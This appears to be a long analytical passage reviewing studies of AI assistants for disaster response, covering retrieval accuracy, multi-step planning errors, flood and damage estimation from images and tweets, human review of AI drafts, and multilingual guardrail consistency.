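Entropy is 0 when the controller is certain of the question's type and rises as the four probabilities become more equal. Below 0.3, the controller searches the passages directly. From 0.3 up to 0.7, it works through the levels of the tree, and at 0.7 or above it combines evidence from text and images. With natural logarithms, a question that is 97% likely to be factual and 1% likely to be each of the other types has an entropy of 0.17, so the controller searches the passages directly. If those probabilities are 70% and 10% instead, the entropy is 0.94, and the controller combines text and images.

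The formula measures uncertainty about the type of question, not about the answer. "How many wheelchair vans does the county have?" is plainly a factual question, so it would probably get the direct search even if two documents gave different numbers. Yasuno wants conflicting documents to trigger a deeper search, but doesn't explain how conflicts would change the formula's probabilities.

#### Checking the claims against the results

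Yasuno tested the system on 500 questions: 150 about immediate response, 200 about planning the recovery and 150 about long-term analysis. The table gives the scores, where 1 is the maximum. Ranking quality measures how high the relevant material appears in the results.

| Method | Ranking quality | Grounding | Task decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Standard retrieval | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
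| Text and image search without a tree | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Text-only RAPTOR | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| RAPTOR-AI | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The paper's headline claims mostly don't match these scores.

| Claimed gain | Gain over standard retrieval | Gain over text-only RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition: 27% | 53% | 34% |
| Ranking quality: 18% | 42% | 21% |
| Grounding: 31% | 31% | 28% |
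| Retrieval precision: 23% | No score given | No score given |

Yasuno describes the 18% as a gain over standard retrieval and the 27% as a gain over "static retrieval approaches", but no method in the table produces either figure. Yasuno also gives the controller's contribution to ranking quality as 5.4% in one part of the paper and as 4.4%, which matches the scores, in the next.

The two mismatched gains claimed in the text are smaller than those in the table, so this doesn't look like exaggeration. The text and the table may come from different versions of the experiment, but readers can't tell which figures are correct.

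If the table is correct, the improvement is large. The task decomposition score rose from 0.56 for the text-only version to 0.63 with images, 0.71 with the controller added, and 0.75 after fine-tuning the model on lessons from past disasters. The controller produced the largest gain, 0.08, slightly more than the 0.07 from images.

The paper defines task decomposition accuracy as the ability to break complex scenarios into "actionable subtasks", but gives no scoring formula, number of raters or error margins, so a score of 0.75 could be the share of correct steps, the share of correct plans or an average mark. It is also unclear how to score task decomposition for a question that asks for a historical comparison. If the score were the share of the 500 questions that the system passed, the 95% margin of error would be about four percentage points. The lead over text-only RAPTOR would then be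 far too large to be chance, but chance might explain the gain from fine-tuning.

Yasuno did not test the system with responders. Its fixed document collection doesn't show which vehicles and shelters are available today, so the system can't reliably meet the last of the care-home requirements.

### How errors add up

Suppose that 0.75 is the chance of getting any one step right, and that the care-home plan has five steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is right is

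$$0.75^5\approx 0.24$$

Only about one plan in four would then be free of errors, assuming that errors are independent. But one error may lead to others. If an assistant wrongly assumes that all 40 residents can walk, it will probably choose the wrong vehicles and destination and assign too few staff. Errors may therefore cluster in some plans and leave others with none. In the extreme case, 75% of plans would be completely right and the other 25% completely wrong.

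The score may not be a rate per step either. If 0.75 is the share of plans that are completely right, each step of a five-step plan would have to be right about 94% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. If it is an average mark from raters, we can't calculate from it how many plans are right.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), who also built DisastQA, measured in *DisasterBench* how performance changes with the length of a plan. They gave 14 models descriptions of 26 software tools for jobs such as predicting flood depth or assessing damage to buildings. For each of 233 tasks, the model had to choose the tools, put them in order and connect the output of one to the input of the next. A plan counted as correct only if every detail matched the reference plan.

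Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result, 73%. It was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but got only about 53% to 61% of four-step tasks right, depending on the prompting method. If errors were independent, a model that got single steps right 97% of the time would complete 89% of four-step tasks, so the steps in longer plans must be harder, perhaps because the model has to keep track of earlier results. An agency that tests an assistant on one task at a time could seriously overestimate how well it plans.

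With four of the five prompting methods, the first error in a failed plan was usually choosing the wrong tool, such as one that detects objects in fog when the task needed one for low light. The next most common was giving a tool the wrong inputs. With a simple prompt, for example, Llama-3.3-70B chose all the right tools in 61% of tasks but produced a fully correct plan in only 39%. Some plans also included plausible but unnecessary steps.

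Asking a model to reason before writing the plan usually helped, but it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 58% to 36%. Chen and colleagues traced the drop to a conflict between free-form reasoning and the strict output format, so a low score can partly reflect formatting problems rather than bad planning.

The scoring is stricter than *GeoFaham*'s because a workable alternative or a harmless extra step counts as a failure. The researchers tested the models in the spring of 2026, so newer ones may do better. Only three of the tasks have more than four steps, and nobody ran the plans. Software tools are also easier to organise than agencies, which may be busy or refuse a request.

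### Too few actions or too many

An assistant can avoid leaving out needed steps by recommending almost everything. Grigorev, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Traffic Incident Response Plans using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found this in an experiment with older models and no retrieval. They gave the models logs of 200 traffic incidents in California and a list of 21 possible actions, such as closing a lane or calling an ambulance. They compared the models' choices with solutions people had prepared.

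| Model | Agreement with the human solutions | Needed actions missed | Unnecessary actions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 372 | 225 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 132 | 1,547 |

GPT-4o agreed with the human solutions 86% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 82% that a model would score by never recommending any action. The paper's averages imply that each incident needed about 3.9 actions, or roughly 775 in total, and that GPT-4o missed almost half of them.

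Gemini 1.5 Pro missed only about a sixth of the needed actions but added nearly eight unnecessary ones per incident. Sending an extra ambulance to a minor crash does no harm at the scene, but it can harm a patient elsewhere who needs that ambulance. A score that ignores unnecessary actions would not reflect this harm.

The action "Evacuate or Secure" appeared in 92 of the human solutions. Gemini 1.5 Flash recommended it twice and Grok 2 never did. The label also covers securing a crash scene, so these were not all missed evacuations. The human solutions are partly based on what responders did or what could be inferred from the log, which wasn't necessarily the best response.

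### Train doors in Shanghai

*Emergency Operation Scheme Generation for Urban Rail Transit Train Door Systems* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had practitioners judge AI-written plans in a narrower field. The study used records of 776 door faults on Shanghai's urban rail network from 2019 to 2024. Its assistant searches manuals, rules and past cases, then generates a numbered scheme with a role and a source for each step. In one sample scheme, for a door that won't lock during rush hour, the driver reports the fault, looks for an obstruction, isolates the door with a special key, checks the status display and resumes service when the signals allow it.

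The best search combined vectors and keywords with a reranker. Its first five results included 78% of the relevant passages (a recall of 0.78), compared with 63% for vectors alone and 55% for keywords alone. The text it retrieved covered 71% of the key actions and rules that the schemes needed. The model had to supply the rest from its training or leave it out.

Huang and colleagues compared five versions of the assistant.

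| Version | Correct format | Steps with the right role | Usable schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 28% | 35% | 15% |
| General model with retrieval | 47% | 52% | 26% |
| Small fine-tuned model with retrieval | 58% | 69% | 41% |
| Also trained on format and roles | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Also trained on citations | 88% | 91% | 83% |

Retrieval helped, but most of the improvement came after the switch to a different, fine-tuned model, which makes the effect of basic fine-tuning hard to separate from that of the new model. The last three versions use the same model, so the rise from 41% to 83% is better evidence that training on format, roles and citations works.

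A scheme counted as usable if it had the required format, suitable roles, practical steps that didn't contradict each other and, where the version used retrieval, citations. Good advice in the wrong format failed, so the 85% of the general model's schemes that were unusable were not necessarily dangerous. Format explains only part of the difference between versions. Among correctly formatted schemes, the usable share rose from about 54% for the general model to 94% for the best version.

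These results also suggest that errors can cluster. If 91% of roles are right and errors are independent, a five-step scheme like the one in the sample has a 62% chance of having every role right, yet the practitioners found 83% of the schemes usable. Either the mistakes were concentrated in a few schemes or the practitioners overlooked some of the mistakes. They almost certainly accepted some schemes containing steps without a valid citation, because 27% of all steps lacked one.

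#### What still went wrong

In the best version, 44% of the remaining format failures happened because the text exceeded a length limit. Stormwise lost some answers for the same reason. Raising the limit or shortening the sources could help, and Huang and colleagues suggest generating the mandatory parts of a scheme first.

Errors of judgement are harder to fix. Of the remaining role errors, 31% violated standard operating procedures, or about 3% of all steps. The researchers propose stronger rule-based checks for these. The fixed format should make such checks easier, since ordinary software can verify that one step comes before another or that only an authorised person carries it out.

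Ten dispatchers and frontline staff judged about 150 test cases, and only one person rated each case. The collection of past cases appears to include all 776 incidents, including the test cases, so the search may have found a record of how staff had handled the same fault. That would make the results too favourable. Door faults also recur and have detailed manuals, and most of those in the study didn't disrupt service, so a flood affecting several agencies would be a much harder test.

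### Information lost between agencies

In a large emergency, each agency has information that the others lack. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tested how well groups of AI agents combine such information. It used 93 disaster cases made from daily facts about real events. GPT-4o divided the facts among about 5.5 agents on average, with roles such as fire department, hospital and transport authority. One agent had misleading information, and the overview they all shared also contained false statements.

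The agents had to identify the unreliable source, reconstruct the correct set of facts and choose the best response from a list. The table gives averages for the disaster cases across seven models. In ReGround, the researchers' own method, the system compares the agents' information and removes unsupported facts from the shared overview before choosing a response.

| Task | Ordinary collaboration | ReGround | Complete, reliable information |
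|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the unreliable source | 16% | 74% | 80% |
| Reconstruct the facts | 58% | 78% | 87% |
| Choose the best response | 64% | 72% | 84% |

With ordinary collaboration, the agents were no better at finding the unreliable source than random guessing, which would succeed about 18% of the time. They often chose the best response anyway, because that choice didn't depend on the false information.

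False information in the agents' shared notes can cause trouble later, even if their first answer is correct. Suppose the agents correctly send the care-home residents to a home north of the river, but their notes wrongly list the east bridge as open. The first evacuation goes well, but a second group of vans later heads for the bridge. Wan and colleagues tested for this delayed effect in 100 healthcare cases in which the agents had answered correctly but kept false information. When the researchers asked for a broader treatment plan, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on reliable information. Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary variation between generated plans, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with disasters.

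Assistants can also lose information when every source is reliable. In another healthcare experiment, GPT-4o's score for reconstructing the facts fell from about 0.88 to 0.58 when the researchers divided accurate information among several agents. Its share of correct answers fell much less, from 94% to 88% in one set of cases and from 91% to 80% in the other, so marking only the final answer would have hidden most of the loss.

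Practitioners in the Pacific Northwest laboratory's exercises asked for a single shared picture, but a false entry in it could mislead every agency at once. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents did worse if they saw a corrupted overview before discussing their own information than if they saw it afterwards. When the overview was reliable, seeing it early brought little benefit. For AI agents, at least, it seems better to compare the separate reports before seeing a shared overview.

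The main test suits ReGround because there is always exactly one misleading agent to find. The method still helped in harder versions with several unreliable agents, but it scored only 61%. GPT-4o also wrote the possible responses and decided which was best, and the paper doesn't mention responders checking those choices. With 93 cases, the margin of error for a single model's score is about 10 percentage points.

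### AI-written incident action plans

There appears to be no published test in which emergency managers score AI-written incident action plans, the documents that guide each operational period. RAND's list of critical open research questions includes whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks. Its survey of products divided the field into 45 task areas, so success at one, such as summarising reports, would be weak evidence about planning.

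Goecks and Waytowich (2023) presented DisasterResponseGPT, which generates several plans of action within seconds from a description of a scenario. The prompt includes guidelines for disaster response and planning, and users can ask for changes to the plans. They reported that the plans were comparable to human ones, but described the results as preliminary.

*RESPONSE* (2025), a benchmark of questions about what to do in a crisis, used 50 human judges who were college-educated and had basic familiarity with disasters but were not practitioners. They rated an answer's correctness by whether they would follow its advice, which measures how convincing the answer is. A layperson might follow a plan that sends the vans out before anyone has confirmed the beds.

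GPT-4o separately rated the answers for their use of resources and their suitability for the time and place. These are the right criteria, but a model can't determine from the text of a plan whether the county's two wheelchair vans are already in use. None of the tests described here checked a plan against a live list of available resources.

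## How reliable are assistants that read images as well as text?

A multimodal assistant takes images or sensor readings as well as text. During a flood, it might combine an aerial photograph, a rain gauge reading and a resident's post to estimate how much of a neighbourhood is under water. The software can give the model the image itself, or it can caption each image and search the captions like any other text, as RAPTOR-AI does. A caption such as "flooded street with several houses" is easy to find, but it leaves out whether the water has reached the doors.

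### What each source can show

| Source | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial image | Water over a wide area, collapsed buildings | Water indoors; conditions before or after the picture |
| Photograph from the ground | Water against a door, a blocked road | Anything outside the frame; often the place and time |
| Rain gauge | How much rain fell at one spot | Where the water went |
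| Post or call for help | Conditions at that moment, including indoors | How far the flood extends; whether the report is true |

Timing errors are easy to miss because a picture of a dry road looks the same whether the flood is over or hasn't arrived yet. *Continuous Flood Nowcasting in South Asia* (2026) gives a delay of about one to three days before satellite data are ready to use. According to *EuroFlood* (2026), an index of flood maps from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, the satellites can miss water under vegetation and in dense cities, as well as entire floods that rise and drain between passes. In *Assimilation of SWOT Altimetry Data for Riverine Flood Reanalysis* (2025), a reconstruction of a river flood underestimated the peak at one station because the peak came between satellite passes on days 18 and 21.

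Photographs from the ground often lack a reliable location. In *Decoding the Disaster*, Yin, Deuser and colleagues (2026) assembled 26,340 images to test whether software can place such photographs by matching them with street-view and satellite pictures. Collapsed buildings and debris make matching harder because they remove landmarks. An earlier system, CVDisaster, located street-level disaster images with about 80% accuracy (Yang, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *DamageArbiter*), so about one photograph in five could send a crew to the wrong place.

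### CrisiSense-RAG and Hurricane Harvey

*CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) tests a system on the flooding that Hurricane Harvey caused in the Houston area in August 2017. For each ZIP code, the system estimates the share of land under water at the flood's peak and the average percentage damage per building. The paper compares these estimates with a federal flood map and an existing set of damage estimates. The water peaked on 27 and 28 August, but the aerial photographs date from 31 August, when most of it had drained from the streets.

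The system uses 3,507 aerial images, 458,453 tweets, 26,107 calls to Houston's 311 city service line, rain gauge readings, and federal records of losses in earlier disasters. Fewer than 1% of tweets include coordinates, so it searches for posts that mention local streets or landmarks, but 40% of the tweets it retrieved named no street or neighbourhood.

#### How it combines text and images

A model makes one estimate from the text and another from the images. If the images confirm flooding, the software takes a weighted average of the text estimate $T$ and the image estimate $V$:

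$$E=\frac{w_T T+w_V V}{w_T+w_V}$$

When the confirmation is strong, the weight on the text estimate, $w_T$, is between 0.70 and 0.80, and the weight on the image estimate, $w_V$, is between 0.20 and 0.30, depending on the model's stated confidence in each estimate. If the images show no flooding, the software ignores them and uses the text estimate, $T$. For damage, images can raise the text estimate but never lower it. The reasoning is that water drains away before the photographs are taken, while debris stays.

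The paper's best example doesn't fit this rule. For ZIP code 77040, the text estimate was 35% and the image estimate was 60%. The published weights allow a final estimate of at most 42.5%, but the reported one was 45.1%, exactly the true figure, so the software must have done something different in this case.

#### What each source contributed

The table gives the average error in percentage points. The flood figures cover the 110 ZIP codes with aerial images, and the damage figures cover 104 of them. The version without tweets still had images and the other text sources.

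| Model | Flooding: text only | Flooding: text and images | Flooding: no tweets | Damage: text only | Damage: text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.9 | 13.0 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22.1 | 19.6 | 27.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.5 | 8.9 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 14.5 |

Tweets helped all four models estimate flooding, and removing them from the full system raised the error by 4.4 to 7.5 points. Images helped only two of the models. They halved GPT-5-mini's error but made almost no difference to either Gemini model.

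Adding images made Qwen 3.5's damage estimates slightly better and GPT-5-mini's clearly worse. Aerial photographs can't show the floors and walls that floodwater ruins. The rule for combining damage estimates may also have contributed to these results, since an image estimate that is too high raises the combined estimate, while one that is too low has no effect.

The text-only version had different instructions from the full system, which could have accounted for part of GPT-5-mini's improvement on flooding. Another version makes this less likely. With the full system's general instructions and captions in place of images, GPT-5-mini's error was 18.4 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this result that captions are a poor substitute for images with this model, but they instructed the model to ignore the captions when estimating flooding, so the test can't support that conclusion.

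#### Where the estimates went wrong

Some individual errors were much larger than the average. In ZIP code 77026, 72.3% of the land flooded, but the system estimated 35%. The tweets it found were mostly about closed highways, which reveal little about flooding on the surrounding streets. In ZIP code 77056, it estimated 70% when the true figure was 37.7%, after retrieving posts that described a road as a river and a bayou as far over its banks. Estimates also tended to be too low on the outskirts, where fewer people posted.

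The image analysis failed and returned 0% in both of these ZIP codes and in one of the paper's two success stories. A 0% could mean that the model found no water or that it never analysed the picture. An empty list of weather alerts is ambiguous in the same way.

The test also gave the models hindsight. The full system's prompt included the dates of the peak, which an official on 27 August would not have known. It also stated that most of the water had receded before the photographs were taken, and included an instruction to trust the text. The text-only prompt set a minimum flood estimate of 15% for any ZIP code in the county if there were tweets about flooding in the Houston area. The models are also much newer than the hurricane, so they may have learned from their training data which neighbourhoods flooded.

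The paper doesn't compare its results with a simple baseline, such as giving every ZIP code the same estimate, so it is hard to tell how good an average error of 9 or 11 points is. Because the paper covers only one event, its results are better evidence that such a system can reconstruct a flood for recovery work than that it can direct rescuers during one.

### Counting damaged buildings

Comparing models with a simple baseline can change how their results look. In *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pairs of satellite images from before and after 15 disasters and asked for counts. Each image covers a square about 820 metres wide. They compared both models with their own system, SIREN, which finds and classifies each building and road, then counts them with ordinary code. They also scored a baseline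 that always answers zero. The table shows the average error per image pair for four of the eight questions.

| Count | SIREN | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 2.90 | 4.74 | 5.97 | 9.31 |
| Destroyed buildings | 1.13 | 1.84 | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| Blocked road segments | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Destroyed homes | 0.37 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 0.59 |

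The baseline's error equals the average true count, so an image pair had 9.3 damaged buildings on average. Claude's count was off by about half that number. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the baseline on four of the eight questions, which is possible only if it sometimes reported more than twice the true number. An agency that used such counts to allocate crews could send them to streets with little damage.

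SIREN had an advantage because it trained on other images from the same 15 disasters, while Claude and GPT had no special training. Gupta and colleagues wrote SIREN's program for each question by hand, so they did not test whether it can interpret an official's question. They ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort after a small trial in which high effort improved one count and worsened another. None of these conditions explains why a model would do worse than answering zero every time.

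Asking Claude to list the relevant buildings before counting them didn't help either. In a trial on validation images, this raised its error by about 18%. The researchers also estimate that answering all eight questions for an area of 100 square kilometres would take Claude about 1.5 hours and GPT-6.1 Sol about four hours, compared with less than two minutes for SIREN.

### Reading photographs from the ground

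*DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models with 4,405 questions about 1,395 images, nearly all disaster scenes. GPT-4.1-mini did best, with 91% on yes/no questions and 83% on open ones. Scores were much lower for some of the most useful questions. On open questions about the people and property exposed to a hazard, which often require counting, the models averaged about 58%. On yes/no questions about access, such as whether a road is usable, they scored between 72% and 84%, where random guessing would score 50%.

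Some of the mistakes would matter in a rescue. GPT-4.1-mini answered that no vehicle was submerged when the picture clearly showed one. Two other models reported that a fire dancer was on fire. *DisasterInsight* (2026) found a similar pattern with satellite images, where models did better on visible damage than on counting or on identifying what a building is used for.

Grading the severity of damage is also difficult. Yang and colleagues used 2,556 street-level images from Horseshoe Beach, Florida, taken after Hurricane Milton in 2024. People had graded the damage in each image as mild, moderate or severe. An image-only model matched 74.3% of these grades. The best model that worked only from written descriptions of the images matched 63.1%, and always answering "moderate" would have matched 46.8%. The descriptions were useful but left out much of what determined the grade.

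DamageArbiter compares the predictions of several models and uses a small classifier to choose an answer when they disagree. This raised accuracy only to 75.9%, but it cut overconfident errors from 70.6% to 16.5%. These figures are presumably shares of the wrong answers, since the image-only model was wrong only about a quarter of the time. The drop in overconfident errors is valuable because an official who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would miss most of the image-only model's errors.

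*Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (Zhang, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) graded disaster severity on a three-level scale, using social media posts that contained both text and images. Training a model on explanations that people had checked raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 78.3%, but it still graded more than one post in five incorrectly.

### When the picture doesn't contain the answer

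An assistant shown a photograph of an empty street should say no if asked whether anyone is visible, but if asked whether anyone is trapped inside a building, it should explain that it can't tell from the photograph.

*DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of about 38,000 images. About a fifth of the questions ask about something absent, such as fire in a picture with no flames or smoke. The annotations also record what is uncertain in a picture, such as whether a digger is demolishing a building or clearing debris. But the main results don't separately score how models handle absent things or whether they admit uncertainty, so they don't show how often a model invents an answer.

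GPT-5 scored 77.7% on the multiple-choice questions, even though it had written the questions and answers itself from its own notes on each picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro audited the test set and people checked samples of it, but the test still partly measures whether a model agrees with GPT-5. That helps the researchers' own models, which learned from GPT-5's annotations. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-5 by 9 to 22 points on a measure of word overlap but by only 2 to 5 points on factual agreement. The 4-billion-parameter version scored below GPT-5 on factual agreement in two of three tasks.

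*VisionTrap* (2025) more directly tests how models handle unanswerable questions, though it uses surreal pictures rather than images of disasters. When given answer options, the older open model LLaVA answered instead of abstaining in 99% of cases. Newer models may do much better, but the disaster tests don't establish that.

### When images and text disagree

The best evidence on conflicting sources comes from general tests of four small open models. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the models answered 83% to 87% of questions correctly from an image alone. When the researchers added text that contradicted the image, only 30% to 47% of the answers matched the image.

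Contradictory text misled Qwen3 much more when the images were blurred. Heavy blur reduced its accuracy on images alone from 85% to 65%, but with contradictory text, it reduced the share of answers that matched the image from 47% to 3%. Smoke or rain on a lens might have a similar effect, so a false post could cause the model to misread a photograph that it would usually have read correctly without the post.

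Telling the model to rely on the image helped only partly, raising the share of answers that matched the image from 47% to 61% for Qwen3 and from 33% to 39% for LLaVA-OneVision. Pan and colleagues got Qwen3 to 80% by adjusting 30 of its attention heads, the internal components that control which parts of the input the model draws on. An agency could do this only with a model whose internals it can change. It also cannot assume that a model always favours text, because on another test Qwen3 followed the image 93% of the time and Qwen2.5 only 7%.

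In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which source the model should follow. During a disaster, the assistant has to work that out, and the answer depends on the question. If a post from Sunday night reports that Elm Street is under water and a photograph from Wednesday shows it dry, both can be accurate. The post is better evidence of whether the street flooded, and the photograph of whether a van can use it now. CrisiSense-RAG's rule of trusting the text suits the question about the past, but applying it to the present could lead someone to close a usable road. The rule also offers no protection against a false report of flooding, because the software discards any image that contradicts the report.

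An assistant should record the time and place of each source and compare these before treating a difference between sources as a conflict. If two sources disagree about the same street at the same hour, it should report both accounts and ask someone to check. Xiao and colleagues' software already records disagreements between text and images, and they recommend manual review when disagreement is high. They did not test whether those disagreements predict errors.

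None of these disaster tests measures how well an assistant handles such a conflict. CLASH, one of the general benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used, tests whether models can detect contradictions between images and text. An emergency version could show an assistant the Elm Street post and photograph twice, with the dates swapped the second time, and check whether its advice to the van driver changes.

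## How much do human decision-makers catch, and how much under time pressure?

Emergency managers have suggested treating an AI assistant like an intern whose work somebody reviews. How well this protects people depends on what the reviewer knows and how much time they have.

### Four forms of oversight

Suppose 1,000 residents ask an assistant within an hour whether they have to leave their homes. The table shows four ways to involve a person. The times are illustrative and assume one minute to compare an answer with the current evacuation map, and three minutes to work out afterwards what the map showed earlier.

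| Form of oversight | What the person must know | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every answer before it goes out | The current order for each address, or where to find it | About 17 people for an hour | Residents wait while the fire moves |
| Review only the answers that software flags | The same, and why the software flagged the answer | 100 minutes in total if it flags 10% | Errors without a flag go straight to residents |
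| Check a sample afterwards | What the order was when the resident asked | Five hours for 100 answers | Too late for anyone who got a wrong answer |
| Use the assistant only to look things up, and make the decision oneself | Enough about the plan and the incident to notice a wrong or missing fact | About a minute per fact to open the source | The official may not open it |

Few local agencies have enough staff to approve every answer, especially since the questions would arrive when staff are busiest. Reviewing only flagged answers takes far fewer people, but the flagging software then matters as much as the assistant.

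Checking a sample of answers can reveal a common fault, such as an outdated map, in time to fix it for later users. But if a reviewer finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen answers, the true error rate could still be about 3%, so sampling can't easily show that serious errors are rare.

### How many faulty answers get through

If a reviewer sees $N$ drafts, a share $e$ of them is faulty and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the faulty ones, then

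$$\text{faulty answers that get through}=N\cdot e\cdot(1-c)$$

If 250 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a reviewer who catches 90% of the faulty ones lets 25 through, and one who catches 60% lets 100 through. These catch rates are illustrative, not measured. If the reviewer discards the faulty drafts they catch and sends the rest, 3.2% of the answers people receive are faulty at the 90% catch rate and 11.8% at the 60% rate.

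More errors can reach the public after an assistant improves if reviewers become less careful. Suppose an update cuts the number of faulty drafts from 250 to 100, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 60% of them instead of 90%. The number that reach the public then rises from 25 to 40.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides some evidence on this question, although the reviewer in its experiments was an AI model checking another model's drafts. The reviewer caught none of the planted defects when it could look nothing up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. In another experiment, 30% of the drafts were defective. When the reviewer was told that the rate was only 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups than when it was told the true rate. Each catch rate rests on only 25 defective drafts, and the exact numbers wouldn't carry over to people, but a person who expects few errors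 also has less reason to check the source.

#### Why omissions are harder to catch

Some errors are hard to catch however carefully a reviewer reads. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, contrasts invented court cases with omitted ones. A lawyer can look up an invented case because the draft names it, but nothing in the draft shows that an important case is missing, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

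Automatic checkers have a similar weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors simply by objecting to more things.

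A reviewer of an evacuation answer can check whether the named shelter is open, but will notice a missing road closure only if they already know about it or look at the road map. A checklist that requires a route field in every evacuation answer could help, because the reviewer would at least see when the field is empty.

### Signpost's pilots

Signpost, the International Rescue Committee's information service for displaced people, is one of the few humanitarian projects with published figures on human review. Its assistant uses retrieval. Data.org, which helped fund the work, lists pilots in Kenya, Greece, Italy, El Salvador, Mexico and Libya in its profile *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*. The International Rescue Committee reports that the early pilots met quality standards roughly 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but that people had to review the answers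 before sharing them.

The organisation doesn't give the number of answers or explain how it measured either figure. With a 70% rise in productivity, someone who used to answer ten questions an hour would answer 17, spending about three and a half minutes on each instead of six. If the 70% doesn't account for review time, the real gain was smaller.

Health care is a useful comparison because clinicians also review AI drafts before sending them to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from the records of 75 health professionals in New York that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which implies that a reply took nearly five minutes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient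 portals* found that clinicians in real pilots almost always had to edit the drafts, and that time savings were inconsistent. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add work.

Signpost's gain may have been larger because its staff answer more standard questions, but the published information isn't enough to tell. An agency that plans its staffing around a 70% gain could leave reviewers too little time to check.

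#### What counted as a good answer

The 75% figure doesn't necessarily mean that three quarters of the answers were factually correct. Signpost chose four standards for its chatbot:

- It responds with sensitivity to people who have been through trauma.
- It fits the answer to the person's own question and uses simple language.
- It does no harm, for example by keeping information confidential and passing serious cases to an expert.
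- It is open about its limits and doesn't promise too much.

The team also considered making accuracy a separate standard, but decided that the four standards covered some of the other ideas on its list. A kind, clear answer with an outdated clinic address might therefore pass. A correct answer might fail because of its tone, so not all of the 250 faulty drafts in the calculation above would be dangerous.

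Signpost's protection officers objected when its chatbot told users what to do in an authoritative tone, and its framework discourages such "directive language". This rule makes sense for a refugee weighing up legal options, but it would cause trouble in an evacuation, when residents need to hear "leave now". Agencies can't simply copy another organisation's quality standards, even if that organisation also works in crises.

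#### From reviewing everything to reviewing less

People also checked the assistant's source material. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) reports that local organisations vetted Signpost's information to keep it up to date and suitable for people in precarious situations. This could prevent outdated answers that a reviewer would miss if they compared a draft only with its source.

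After completing a pilot with people in the loop, Signpost planned software for 2025 that would evaluate answers automatically, which it hoped would cut the time people spent on evaluation by 80%. It also planned a "go/no-go" test to decide whether the assistant could answer people directly, and standards for when the assistant should pass a question to a person. There appear to be no published results for the 80% target or the go/no-go test.

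The International Rescue Committee says the pilots showed that it needed assistants that could recognise their own limits and would answer users directly only after proving reliable. It then built a platform for making and monitoring AI agents. Signpost has since piloted agents in eight countries, mostly to support staff but in some places to deal directly with users. In May 2026, the International Rescue Committee (2026) also launched Sarah, a chat-based career coach for survivors of human trafficking. Correcting an error slowly is less dangerous in career coaching than in an evacuation, so this launch is weak evidence that direct answers would be safe in a disaster.

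### Automatic guardrails in two languages

A guardrail is software that checks an assistant's input or output against a set of rules. An early design of Signpost checked each answer against 58 rules before showing it to the user. Such guardrails can block an answer or send it to a person, so they largely determine which answers a human reviewer sees.

There appears to be no published test of Signpost's own guardrails. Mozilla.ai, a software company, tested three other guardrails on similar material in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. Its researchers wrote 30 questions that an asylum seeker or an official might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 versions. Each guardrail then judged every answer twice, once using a policy written in English and once using its Farsi translation. Because the two policies have the same meaning, an answer should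 get the same verdict both times.

| Guardrail | Answers whose verdict changed with the language of the policy | Compared with a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% to 3% | More lenient, especially with answers in Farsi |
| Glider | 37% to 53% | Stricter |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% to 21% | Usually rejected more answers |

The ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers. For FlowJudge and Glider, a changed verdict means a shift of at least two points on a five-point scale.

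FlowJudge looks best in the first column, but it gave high scores to almost everything. A guardrail that does this will be very consistent but catch very few bad answers. The human rater gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 3.55 out of 5, while FlowJudge gave them 4.65 or more.

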